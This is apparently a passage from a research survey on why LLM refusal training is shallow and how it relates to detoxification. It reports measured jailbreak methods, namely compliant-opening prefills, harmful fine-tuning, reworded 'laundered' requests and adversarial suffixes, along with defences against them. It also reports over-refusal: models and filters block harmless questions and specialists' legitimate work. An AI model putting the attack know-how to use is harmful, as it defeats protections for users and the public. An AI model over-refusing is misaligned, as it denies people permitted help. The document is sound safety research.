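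In the reverse experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat continued from the beginning of a harmful answer. Its rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to 42.1 percent when the supplied opening was five tokens long, 51.5 percent at ten tokens and 57.0 percent at forty. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can supply such an opening, but users of a hosted model can do so only if the interface allows it. The rate levels off well short of 100 percent, so the chat model may keep some resistance later in the response, though the strict scoring could also explain part of the shortfall.

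Fine-tuning can remove the refusal at the start of a response in a few steps. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The gradient was largest at the first few tokens, and the predictions there changed most.

To test whether these early changes mattered, they altered the training objective to discourage changes to the first five tokens much more strongly than changes to later ones. After training on the harmful examples, the model's rate of harmful responses was 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint also helped when the training data were harmless. Teaching the model to summarize conversations raised the rate to 23.4 percent without the constraint and 3.2 percent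 with it, and the constraint only slightly lowered the summaries' scores. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose this constraint, but someone with the weights could leave it out.

*No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning can also undo refusal without relying on the first tokens of the response, so a changed opening can't explain every such failure.

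### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this to training, which rarely shows a model what to do once it has begun to comply with a harmful request. People who write example answers refuse from the first word, because nobody would naturally begin to help someone build a bomb and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on responses the model itself produces. Once almost all of these open with a refusal, compliant openings are so rare that training hardly ever penalizes what follows them.

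The KL penalty favours the same shortcut. The divergence between two models over whole responses is the sum of their divergences at each position, averaged over the trained model's own responses. If the base model refuses a request 2 percent of the time, making it always refuse requires a divergence of at least ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9. The change that achieves this minimum alters only the opening, because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun.

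In theory, though, RLHF aims for a safeguard that also acts after the opening of a response. In the earlier worked example, the ideal training multiplied the odds of a safe response by about 22,000. Suppose that after a compliant opening the base model would switch to a refusal once in 1,000 tries, and that the reward model scores switching as highly as refusing at once. The ideal trained model would then switch about 96 percent of the time. Llama 2 7B Chat switched much less often, presumably because its training included few responses that could have taught it to. If so, the weakness comes from how training approximates its target, and the formula that RLHF shares with detoxification doesn't predict it.

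*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the size of the training signal. When a model trains on example text, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's logit is p − 1, and its magnitude is the size of the signal. If the base model gives a refusal's first word a probability of 0.02, the signal is 0.98, while a later word with a probability of 0.99 produces a signal of only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of every later token, fine-tuning or DPO will barely change those predictions.

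Real models only partly meet this condition. In the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but to around 0.5 rather than 1. At 0.5, half the maximum signal remains and the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the condition. The effect they describe probably contributes to the shortcut but seems too small to produce it alone.

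Other explanations also concern the training signal. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the gradient concentrates on the positions where a response's harmfulness is decided and vanishes after them. Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens get a stronger signal because they influence every later prediction. According to Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, the preference data may also be partly responsible, since the difference between preferred and rejected responses often lies in their early tokens. These explanations are compatible, and it is unclear how much each contributes.

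### Training on responses that begin badly

Qi and colleagues addressed this by supplying the missing examples. For 256 harmful requests, they built training texts that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch abruptly to a refusal. The harmful part was empty half the time and otherwise ran from 1 to 100 tokens. The training objective covered only the refusal, so the model learned to recover from the harmful text but not to write it. They also trained the model on ordinary requests paired with its original answers, which helped preserve its other behaviour.

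The table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 7B Chat on the 330 instructions.

| Attack | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Compliant opening, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Compliant opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix found by automatic search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose over the later tokens of harmful answers, as intended. In a standard comparison of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

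Recovery training worked best against the compliant openings used in training and only halved the success rate of adversarial suffixes. The suffix results are also less reliable, because the results of suffix searches vary widely. Bach and colleagues reported an average suffix success rate of 51.0 percent for the same untreated chat model, with a standard deviation of 42.9. The result for compliant openings is more reliable, as *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same recovery training to Llama 3 8B and reduced the success rate of ten-token openings from 81.5 to 0.6 percent.

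Lyu and colleagues found that this protection was weaker when harmful text appeared later in the response, after the start of a refusal. With 25 tokens of such text, a Llama 2 model with recovery training gave harmful responses 18.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent when the text came at the start. With 100 tokens in the later position, the rate was 34.3 percent. Training on harmful text at varied positions reduced these rates to between 2.7 and 5.9 percent. The original recovery training had taught the model to recover mainly at the positions where harmful text appeared in its training examples, which looks like mismatched generalization across positions in a response.

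Bach and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no new training and closely resembles DExperts. At each step, it takes the tokens that the base model prefers more than the chat model does and lowers their scores in proportion to the difference. For those tokens, the new score is

z_chat + α(z_chat − z_base)

This is the DExperts formula with the chat model as both the steered model and the expert, and the base model as the anti-expert. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of four-token compliant openings from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and the divergence from the base model stayed between 10.0 and 6.0 over the first twenty tokens. Most general ability scores changed by less than two points. A method developed against insults can therefore extend refusal past the opening tokens of a response. However, it requires running two models, and this test used fixed openings rather than an attacker who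 adapted to the defence.

### Deciding before answering

If a short opening largely determines the rest of a response, a developer can put an explicit decision there. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for deciding to comply when the conversation was built to be harmless and to refuse when it was built to be harmful.

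On five tests of multi-turn attacks, the average share of safe responses rose from 59.9 to 90.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent for Qwen3 8B. Given the same instructions, the trained and untrained models diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and then less afterward. So the safeguard still acts in a short stretch of text, but that stretch now contains a judgment about the request instead of a stock apology. Removing the decision line worsened results more than removing the assessment. The safeguard also increased over-refusal, with Llama declining 20.4 percent of one set of harmless requests, up from 10.0 percent.

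An early judgment can still be wrong. Fang and colleagues put a small classifier in front of the model to sort requests into harmful, harmless and uncertain. The classifier often labeled a harmful request with a compliant opening as harmless, so they sent even the requests labeled harmless to a model with recovery training.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which might help them avoid the problem by giving them time to reconsider. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, argue that jailbreaks that disguise a request work because refusal training lacks such reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that reasoning-based safety training kept divergence from the base model high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. This divergence shows that the model's predictions changed, but not that the model used its chain of thought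 to decide how to answer.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found little sign of deliberation in four open-weight reasoning models. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Given one response that would end in refusal and one that would end in compliance, the classifier could tell which was which 84 to 95 percent of the time. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, even when the later text seemed to weigh both sides. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30 percent of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

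Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, give reasoning a larger role. They sampled several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers from each chain. Whether the model refused sometimes differed between chains, but varied much less between answers from the same chain. For some prompts in a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain largely determined the outcome. The model nearly always complied when it began by treating a criminal question as its own puzzle, and always refused when it began by noting that someone was asking the question. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome settled more gradually.

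The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yamaguchi and colleagues traced the outcome sentence by sentence only for prompts where different chains of thought led to different results, while Ri and colleagues pooled all their prompts, many of which probably had an obvious answer. In both studies, an early stretch of text often determines the outcome. For these models, reasoning seems to have moved that stretch from the start of the answer into the chain of thought more than it has eliminated it.

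### Inside the model after a compliant opening

A compliant opening doesn't change the model's internal representation of the request, because later tokens can't affect the states computed for earlier ones. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied the effect of such openings, mostly in small open models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a compliant opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 3 percent. A classifier applied to the internal state at the end of each request rated the requests the model then answered just as harmful as those it had refused.

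Kwon then added the direction for harmfulness back into the model's internal state at different points in the response. Adding it over the first half restored refusal in 42 percent of cases, as much as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6 percent, even at double strength. A random direction of the same size restored refusal in about 14 percent, so part of the effect came from disruption alone. The early part of the response clearly matters most, but no single direction controls whether the model refuses.

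Kwon also tested a base model with no safety training. Stopping the early response from drawing on the supplied opening cut harmful content from 64 to 25 percent, while an equally large disruption elsewhere left it at 64 percent. The opening therefore works mainly through ordinary text continuation, which base models do too. This is good evidence for the single-failure view, at least for this kind of attack. Refusal training changed where the safeguard acts, but once the safeguard fails, the model continues the response through the same tendency that made GPT-2 finish an insult.

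The model may also become less able to recognise harm as it writes. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that after the first token or two, Llama 3 8B's chat version assigned harmful text about the same probability as its base version did. The internal states for harmful and harmless responses also became harder to tell apart as the harmful response grew longer. They trained the model to shift its internal states for harmful answers towards those for safe and relevant ones.

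The safeguard normally acts in the first few tokens of a response, but a model may still be able to refuse well after that point. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a defence that inserts the marker for the start of the model's turn partway through a harmful response. This reactivates refusal, even after a jailbreak has succeeded.

### The missing comparison for detoxified models

No published work seems to have compared a detoxified model with its base model token by token, so the claim that detoxification acts along the whole text is inferred from how the methods work rather than from a measurement like that of Qi and colleagues. Detoxification research still scores whole continuations. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports the worst of 25 continuations, much as Gehman and colleagues did in 2020, and *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) compares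 PPLM, DExperts and DPO on whole continuations.

Some methods already compute most of what the comparison needs. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) steers the text by subtracting one model's probabilities from another's at every token. The closest existing measurement is in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025), which adjusts a model's responses as the model runs. It found that the divergence was spread over all positions and that words such as "cannot" and "illegal" became more likely throughout the response, but it tested harmful requests rather than toxic continuations.

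The missing experiment is to measure Dₖ along toxic continuations written by untreated GPT-2, for versions detoxified with DExperts, further training on non-toxic text, and DPO. This would take little compute. If the change is spread evenly over 20 tokens, the first five will account for a quarter of the total. An insult can come anywhere in a continuation, so positions should also be counted from the first toxic word. Measuring Dₖ on harmless continuations would show how much of the divergence is unrelated to toxicity. A second test would give each model the first few tokens of each toxic continuation and measure how much less toxic the rest is from the treated models than from untreated GPT-2.

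DExperts would probably diverge from its base model wherever its expert and anti-expert disagree. That divergence might shrink after several toxic words, if the expert and anti-expert both then predict more toxic words. In that case, the safeguard could act at any point in the response, but toxic context would easily override it.

The DPO version would be the most informative, because developers also use DPO to train refusals, but a non-toxic continuation, unlike a refusal, has no stock opening. If its divergence were also concentrated at the start, preference training itself would be the likely cause of shallow alignment, whereas if it were spread out, the fixed wording of refusals would be the better explanation. Lee and colleagues found that DPO shifted GPT-2's internal state in a fairly consistent direction, which suggests that the change is spread out, but they did not measure it by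 position.

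## Whether the safeguard responds to harm or to its surface signs

Detoxification and refusal training both use labelled examples to teach a safeguard what to prevent. If the harmful examples share some other feature, such as a swearword, a dialect or the word "kill", the safeguard can learn to detect that feature instead of the harm and still do well on similar examples. It will then block harmless text that has the feature and let through harmful text that lacks it.

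### How low toxicity scores could go

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind combined three methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They first filtered C4, a large collection of web text, by removing every document whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold, then trained new models from scratch on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22 percent of the documents.

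The second method was an output filter, a separate classifier trained on online comments. The model generated up to four continuations, and the system returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third method was PPLM.

The table gives the share of RealToxicityPrompts prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
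|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Filtered training data (strictest threshold) | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Filtered data and output filter | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The best earlier scores, from GPT-2 with PPLM, were 0.17 and 0.49. The full combination was 17 times better on non-toxic prompts and 6 times better on toxic ones, though the first ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 34 because the combination's score of 0.01 is rounded. PPLM added almost nothing once the other two methods were in place.

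The output filter was the strongest single method, but it reduced toxicity far less than four tries could have if toxic continuations occurred at random. If all toxic prompts were alike, the untreated model's 0.87 would imply that about 7.8 percent of its continuations were toxic, and four in a row would be toxic only 0.004 percent of the time. The filtered model's 0.31 implies a rate of about 1.5 percent, some 400 times higher. Either some prompts led to toxic text nearly every time, leaving the filter nothing better to choose, or the filter and Perspective classified some continuations differently, and probably both happened.

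### What the remaining high scores meant

With toxicity scores this low, Welbl and colleagues tested whether people would notice the improvement. Forty-nine annotators rated 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three ratings per continuation. They also found the treated models less toxic, and their average ratings fell roughly as Perspective's scores did.

After strong detoxification, annotators judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 for toxicity to be harmless. Some of this disagreement is to be expected from any imperfect classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of toxic texts and 1 percent of harmless ones. If 8 percent of a model's output is toxic, about 89 percent of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification cuts the toxic share of the output to 0.1 percent, only about 8 percent of the flagged texts are toxic,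 although the classifier hasn't changed.

But the false alarms followed a pattern. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of all continuations from the untreated model and in 4.1 percent of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, it appeared in 30.2 percent of the high-scoring continuations. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear. Welbl and colleagues conclude that lowering the automatic score further might not make the text less toxic in people's judgment, and might only worsen the side effects.

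### Whose language the models lost

Detoxification's main side effect was to make models worse at predicting text about and by marginalized groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the model's loss, the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. A higher loss means worse prediction.

The strictest data filter raised the loss by 7 percent on the documents that Perspective considered least toxic and, as intended, by more on those scoring 0.5 or higher, where the rise was 34 percent. But it also raised the loss more for sentences about female actors than for those about male actors, although the untreated model had predicted the two almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. The loss also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American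 English than for tweets in White-aligned English, the study's term for the comparison dialect.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) also found that several detoxification methods raised GPT-2's perplexity more on non-toxic tweets that mentioned a minority identity than on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One of the methods, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned a minority identity and by 2.1 on those in White-aligned English.

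GeDi uses a guide model to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text, and this steering has an adjustable strength. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting shown, it was almost 400 times as high. GeDi's formula suggests why the gap grew so fast. If the guide model assigns one dialect a slightly lower probability of being non-toxic throughout, the resulting disadvantage grows exponentially with the steering strength ω, so doubling ω squares the disadvantage (ignoring the rescaling).

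Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models with plain GPT-2. Each model continued the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the detoxified models tended to change the subject, and their continuations of tweets in African-American English were consistently worse in topic, fluency and style.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments the methods learn from. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments are attacks on minorities, so the names of minority groups appear disproportionately in toxic examples. A method that learns to avoid these examples also avoids the dialect and the names.

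Perspective has a similar bias, which affected the evaluation of toxicity as well as the treatment. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their untreated model with tweets, Perspective classified at least one continuation as toxic for 72 percent of the prompts in African-American English and 59 percent of those in White-aligned English. Human annotators found almost no difference, with average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10.

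This kind of damage can also fail to show up in the loss. An output filter that accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's texts can never raise the loss per token by more than −(ln ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. For a 100-token text and an ε of 1 percent, the limit is 0.046, which is hardly noticeable. Welbl and colleagues point out that even a filter that treated every mention of a female actor as toxic would stay within this limit. The average harm a filter does is a poor guide to who is harmed, and this is also true of the misuse filters of 2026.

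### Harmless requests with alarming words

Refusal training produced a similar fault. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Their ten types include homonyms, figures of speech, video games and fictional characters. The researchers also wrote 200 harmful counterparts by changing as little as possible, for instance from killing a Python process to killing a person. Three of them read and classified every response.

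Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38 percent of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. For example, it declined to say where to buy a can of coke. Without the system prompt, the figures were 14 and 15.6 percent. GPT-4 did much better, fully refusing 6.4 percent and partly refusing 2 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral refused almost no harmless questions, but it fully refused only 23.5 percent of the harmful ones. Adding a system prompt about safety raised its full refusals of harmful questions to 87.5 percent and of harmless questions from 0.8 to 9.6 percent.

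Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to what they call lexical overfitting. They suggest that words like "killing" occurred mostly in harmful requests in the safety training data, so the models learned to react to the words. Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same explanation for detoxification. It is plausible for the can of coke example, but Röttger and colleagues couldn't test it because the developers had not published their training data.

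The surface-sign explanation fits some of the refusals less well. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that an explicit context made safe. Asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, it declined to help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life". The model evidently registered the context but applied too broad a rule.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended the test to conversations in *Beyond Over-Refusal*. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9 percent of 340 single questions much like those in XSTest. They also wrote 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or an ethics course, each with 20 prompts that are safe within the scenario but often unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 was again the best of the four models tested, but its average compliance rate on these prompts was a little over 60 percent. They are harder to judge than a question about a can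 of coke because the context that makes them safe is in an earlier message, which might be a pretext.

By August 2026, the original test, XSTest, had become easy. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. None refused more than 2.8 percent of XSTest's harmless questions, but they refused between 15.2 and 45.2 percent of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. The models may have become better at reading context in general, or developers may have trained them on questions like those in XSTest. The FalseReject results suggest that such training accounts for at least part of the improvement on XSTest.

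The same study includes evidence that current refusals depend on more than vocabulary. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and had them rewritten as requests to explain the same topic. In 263 cases the model then complied every time, whereas about 29 would be expected if the rewriting had made no difference. Since the topic stayed the same, the models were responding to the kind of help requested, which is more closely related to harm than particular words are. However, these were borderline requests, and the rewriting probably also removed some alarming words.

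### Harmful requests without alarming words

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) report that the average attack success rate over ten models rose from 3.86 to 87.54 percent on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, after they removed the triggering language. Their rewriting changed more than the vocabulary, so the words alone can't explain the whole increase, and another language model judged which responses were dangerous. Even if the true effect were half as large, a low attack success rate on AdvBench would be weak evidence that a model can resist a careful attacker.

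The collection has other weaknesses as a test. Its requests contain phrases such as "without getting caught", which few real criminals would type, and more than 45 percent of the requests are near-duplicates of others. A model that recognised a few dozen phrases could do well on it. Golchin and Wetter had no access to developers' private tests and training data, but they suspect that these have the same fault, since the models that passed the private tests failed this one.

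A toxicity classifier lets polite burglary instructions through because its definition of toxicity doesn't cover them. A chat model that answers a politely worded harmful request has failed by its own standard, but for a related reason, since it learned to recognise harmful requests partly by their wording. The evidence from Jordan and the evidence from Golchin and Wetter are compatible if current models respond both to what a request asks for and to how alarming it sounds.

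### Scoring jailbreaks by their first words

Researchers made the same kind of mistake in measuring jailbreaks. A once common method was to search a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count the attack as successful if none appeared. Like Perspective's scores, this was quick and repeatable but depended on wording.

Röttger and colleagues compared phrase matching with their own reading of the responses. Of the Mistral model's responses to the 200 harmful requests, phrase matching counted 7.5 percent as refusals, while the readers counted 23.5 percent as full refusals and another 12.5 percent as partial ones. A study that relied on phrase matching would have reported 92.5 percent compliance, when the model fully complied only 64 percent of the time. Phrase matching also mistook compliance for refusal when GPT-4 began its advice on a dead hamster with "I'm sorry to hear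 about your hamster."

GPT-4 was also tried as a judge. It was more flexible but missed most partial refusals, and it refused to classify 11 of the most harmful responses.

Phrase matching was still an unreliable way to count refusals in 2026. In Jordan's tests, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 percent, compared with 20.9 percent when two language models acted as judges, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which declines more conversationally, phrase matching gave 7.0 percent and the judges gave 11.5 percent. GPT-5 mini therefore seemed nearly five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5 under phrase matching, but less than twice as likely according to the judges.

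A classifier that detects harmful content can't detect over-refusal because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, the refusal of a harmless question is safe text. That study therefore used a harm classifier to score attacks and phrase matching to score over-refusal.

Many responses are also neither refusals nor full answers. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models and found full compliance in 52.8 percent of responses, refusals in about 30 percent, and partial compliance, with caveats and omissions, in 15.8 percent. On the riskiest prompts, half of the 18 frontier models sometimes hedged but still helped. A count of refusals doesn't show whether the omitted material was the dangerous part. Somebody has to judge the response to find out, and from 2025 developers began to build this judgment into the safeguards.

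### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI's safe-completion training calculates a response's reward by multiplying its helpfulness score by its safety score. For example, a technical question might be useful to either a hobbyist or an arsonist. If full instructions scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, their reward would be 0.09. A flat refusal scoring 0.1 and 1.0 would get 0.10, and a general explanation without the dangerous details, scoring 0.6 and 0.9, would get 0.54. Training would favour the explanation whether the user phrased the question bluntly or technically, because the omitted details are equally dangerous in both cases.

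Safe-completion training, which judges the model's response rather than the request, should make alarming words in the request matter less. This is consistent with GPT-5's better safety results than o3's on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. The method needs no extra model at run time, so almost all the added work is in training.

It has not ended over-refusal, however. GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5, refused 26.3 percent of the FalseReject prompts in Jordan's tests. The reward also depends on another model's judgment of what is safe. If that model marks answers down for frightening vocabulary, training will teach the chat model to avoid the vocabulary, much as GPT-2 learned to avoid the word "gay". Jailbreaks can also still work, because the trained model has to apply what it learned to new inputs.

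### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, leave the chat model unchanged and place separate models around it. A written constitution lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model uses this list to write many example requests and answers, including translations and versions that imitate known jailbreaks. The classifiers are then trained on these examples.

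Anthropic's system uses one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the answer as the chat model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate gets too high. FUDGE and GeDi instead used the same kind of estimate to reweight the next token, so the model always produced something.

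According to Anthropic, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype safeguard without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation.

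The output classifier evaluated the answer without the question, so an attacker could obtain a harmful answer that looked harmless in isolation. Detoxification researchers would have recognised this weakness, since Perspective has it too. The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

Reading everything this way takes a lot of compute, so the new system works in stages. A lightweight first check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system also uses linear probes on the chat model's internal states, which resemble Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness detector. Anthropic reports that the system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to apply the full classifier to every exchange, and that it refuses 0.05 percent of production traffic. It also withstood the 1,700 hours of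 attacks by testers.

A filter that blocks only 0.05 percent of traffic can still be wrong about most of what it blocks. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful and the filter caught every such exchange, it would block 50 exchanges in every 100,000, and 49 of them would be harmless. Most of Perspective's high scores were false alarms for the same reason. A developer may reasonably accept these errors, since wrongly blocking a question does far less harm than helping with a weapon, but the harm depends on whose questions the filter blocks.

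### What deployed filters blocked in 2026

The filters on Anthropic's 2026 models blocked nearly everything for some specialists. In July, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases in RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Three other models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, refused none. Anthropic's documentation described a fallback in which Opus 4.8 would answer blocked questions, but the fallback seems not to have operated in this study, because the interface listed Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refusals logged across its tests.

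Later models did better. *GlobeBench* (2026), an October test of how well models simulate text-based environments such as games and coding sessions, recorded refusal rates of 80.2 percent for Fable 5 and 64.0 percent for Opus 5, but only about 41 percent for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Only Claude models refused. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 items about code but 11 of the 334 about games. *GlobeBench* attributes the cyber blocks among these refusals to Anthropic's classifiers, which detect requests that could enable cyber harm, such as malware development.

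These rates are not comparable with the 0.05 percent for Constitutional Classifiers++, because the filters, subjects and models differ and ordinary traffic contains few rare-disease cases. But they show how a filter could do little harm on average and still make a model useless for particular jobs. Welbl and colleagues had warned about this problem in 2021, when it affected people whose dialect resembled the toxic examples, and in 2026 it affected doctors and programmers whose work resembled the dangerous examples.

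The filters also assessed outputs less often than their design might suggest. In *GlobeBench*, only 24 of 3,696 refusals included any partial text, which suggests the rest happened before the model wrote anything. In another medical test, 87.2 percent of Fable 5's 305 refusals were empty, while the others contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system then blocked. Blocking early saves computation and prevents leaks, but it means the system classifies a request by its appearance, as refusal training did.

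Of Claude Opus 5's 1,584 refusals, Jordan attributed 794 to Anthropic's classifier and 790 to the model. The classifier blocked 17.4 percent of one collection of supposedly harmless prompts and 16.3 percent of a collection of harmful ones. These similar rates suggest that the classifier responded strongly to subject matter, but they aren't a fair measure of its accuracy because the collections cover different subjects and the classifier may target only a few of them. OpenAI's and Google's models had far fewer classifier blocks, with 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 41 for either Google model.

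*RefusalBench* measures more directly whether refusals follow risk. Its prompts come in groups of three with the same design task but different target proteins: one from ordinary human biology, one from a serious pathogen, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. Weidener and colleagues then compute

J = refusal rate on the riskiest prompts − refusal rate on the harmless ones

A model gets a J of 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest overall refusal rate, so the models that refused most were not the best at distinguishing. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65 percent lower than earlier versions and did no better on the riskiest prompts.

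Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals of Anthropic's models mainly to the filter around them, since 99.8 percent of those refusals carried the same stated reason. Changing the system prompt moved these models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models tested. A separate classifier has an advantage here because context that changes the chat model's response has less effect on the classifier. The comparison covered only five models, and none of the system prompts was an attack.

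A high J still doesn't prove that a safeguard responds to harm itself. The three prompts in a group differ in the names of the protein and the organism, so a filter that only checked for dangerous names would score very well. To rule that out, the test would need some prompts that name a dangerous organism but have an obviously protective purpose, and others that describe a dangerous organism without naming it.

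*BioFirewall* (2026) comes close to the first of these. It asked models to help screen biological sequences for danger, which is itself a safety measure. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 declined 71 and 18 respectively. Both models evidently detected some difference in risk, but they still refused to help people trying to catch dangerous sequences. A toxicity filter does much the same when it blocks a moderator who asks what a slur means.

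### How close this comes to detoxification

Output classifiers and safe-completion training reuse the central idea of detoxification, which is to decide what text is unacceptable and make the model less likely to deliver it. They also share some of its techniques, such as scoring unfinished text or using a second model alongside the first, and some of its faults, including false alarms that mostly affect people who use the same vocabulary as the harmful examples.

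Detecting misuse is much harder than detecting toxicity, though. Most of the information needed to classify toxicity was in the text itself, and ordinary readers could label the training examples, although Welbl and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Classifying misuse requires judging what an answer would enable someone to do. Two explanations of a laboratory method may use the same words and differ in a single step, and only a specialist can tell whether that step matters. The answer may also be in code or in another language, or spread over several messages that are harmless on their own.

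The safeguard also has to account for what the reader could do without the answer. Repeating an insult doesn't make it less rude, but instructions that anyone can find in a textbook add little danger. Wording alone doesn't distinguish those instructions from equally dry ones that tell an attacker something new.

Even a safeguard that judges content perfectly can't resolve the problem of the user's purpose, because the same answer about a software flaw helps an engineer repair it and an attacker exploit it. If the safeguard withholds the dangerous details or blocks the whole subject, an attacker gains less by lying about their purpose, but an honest engineer also gets less help.
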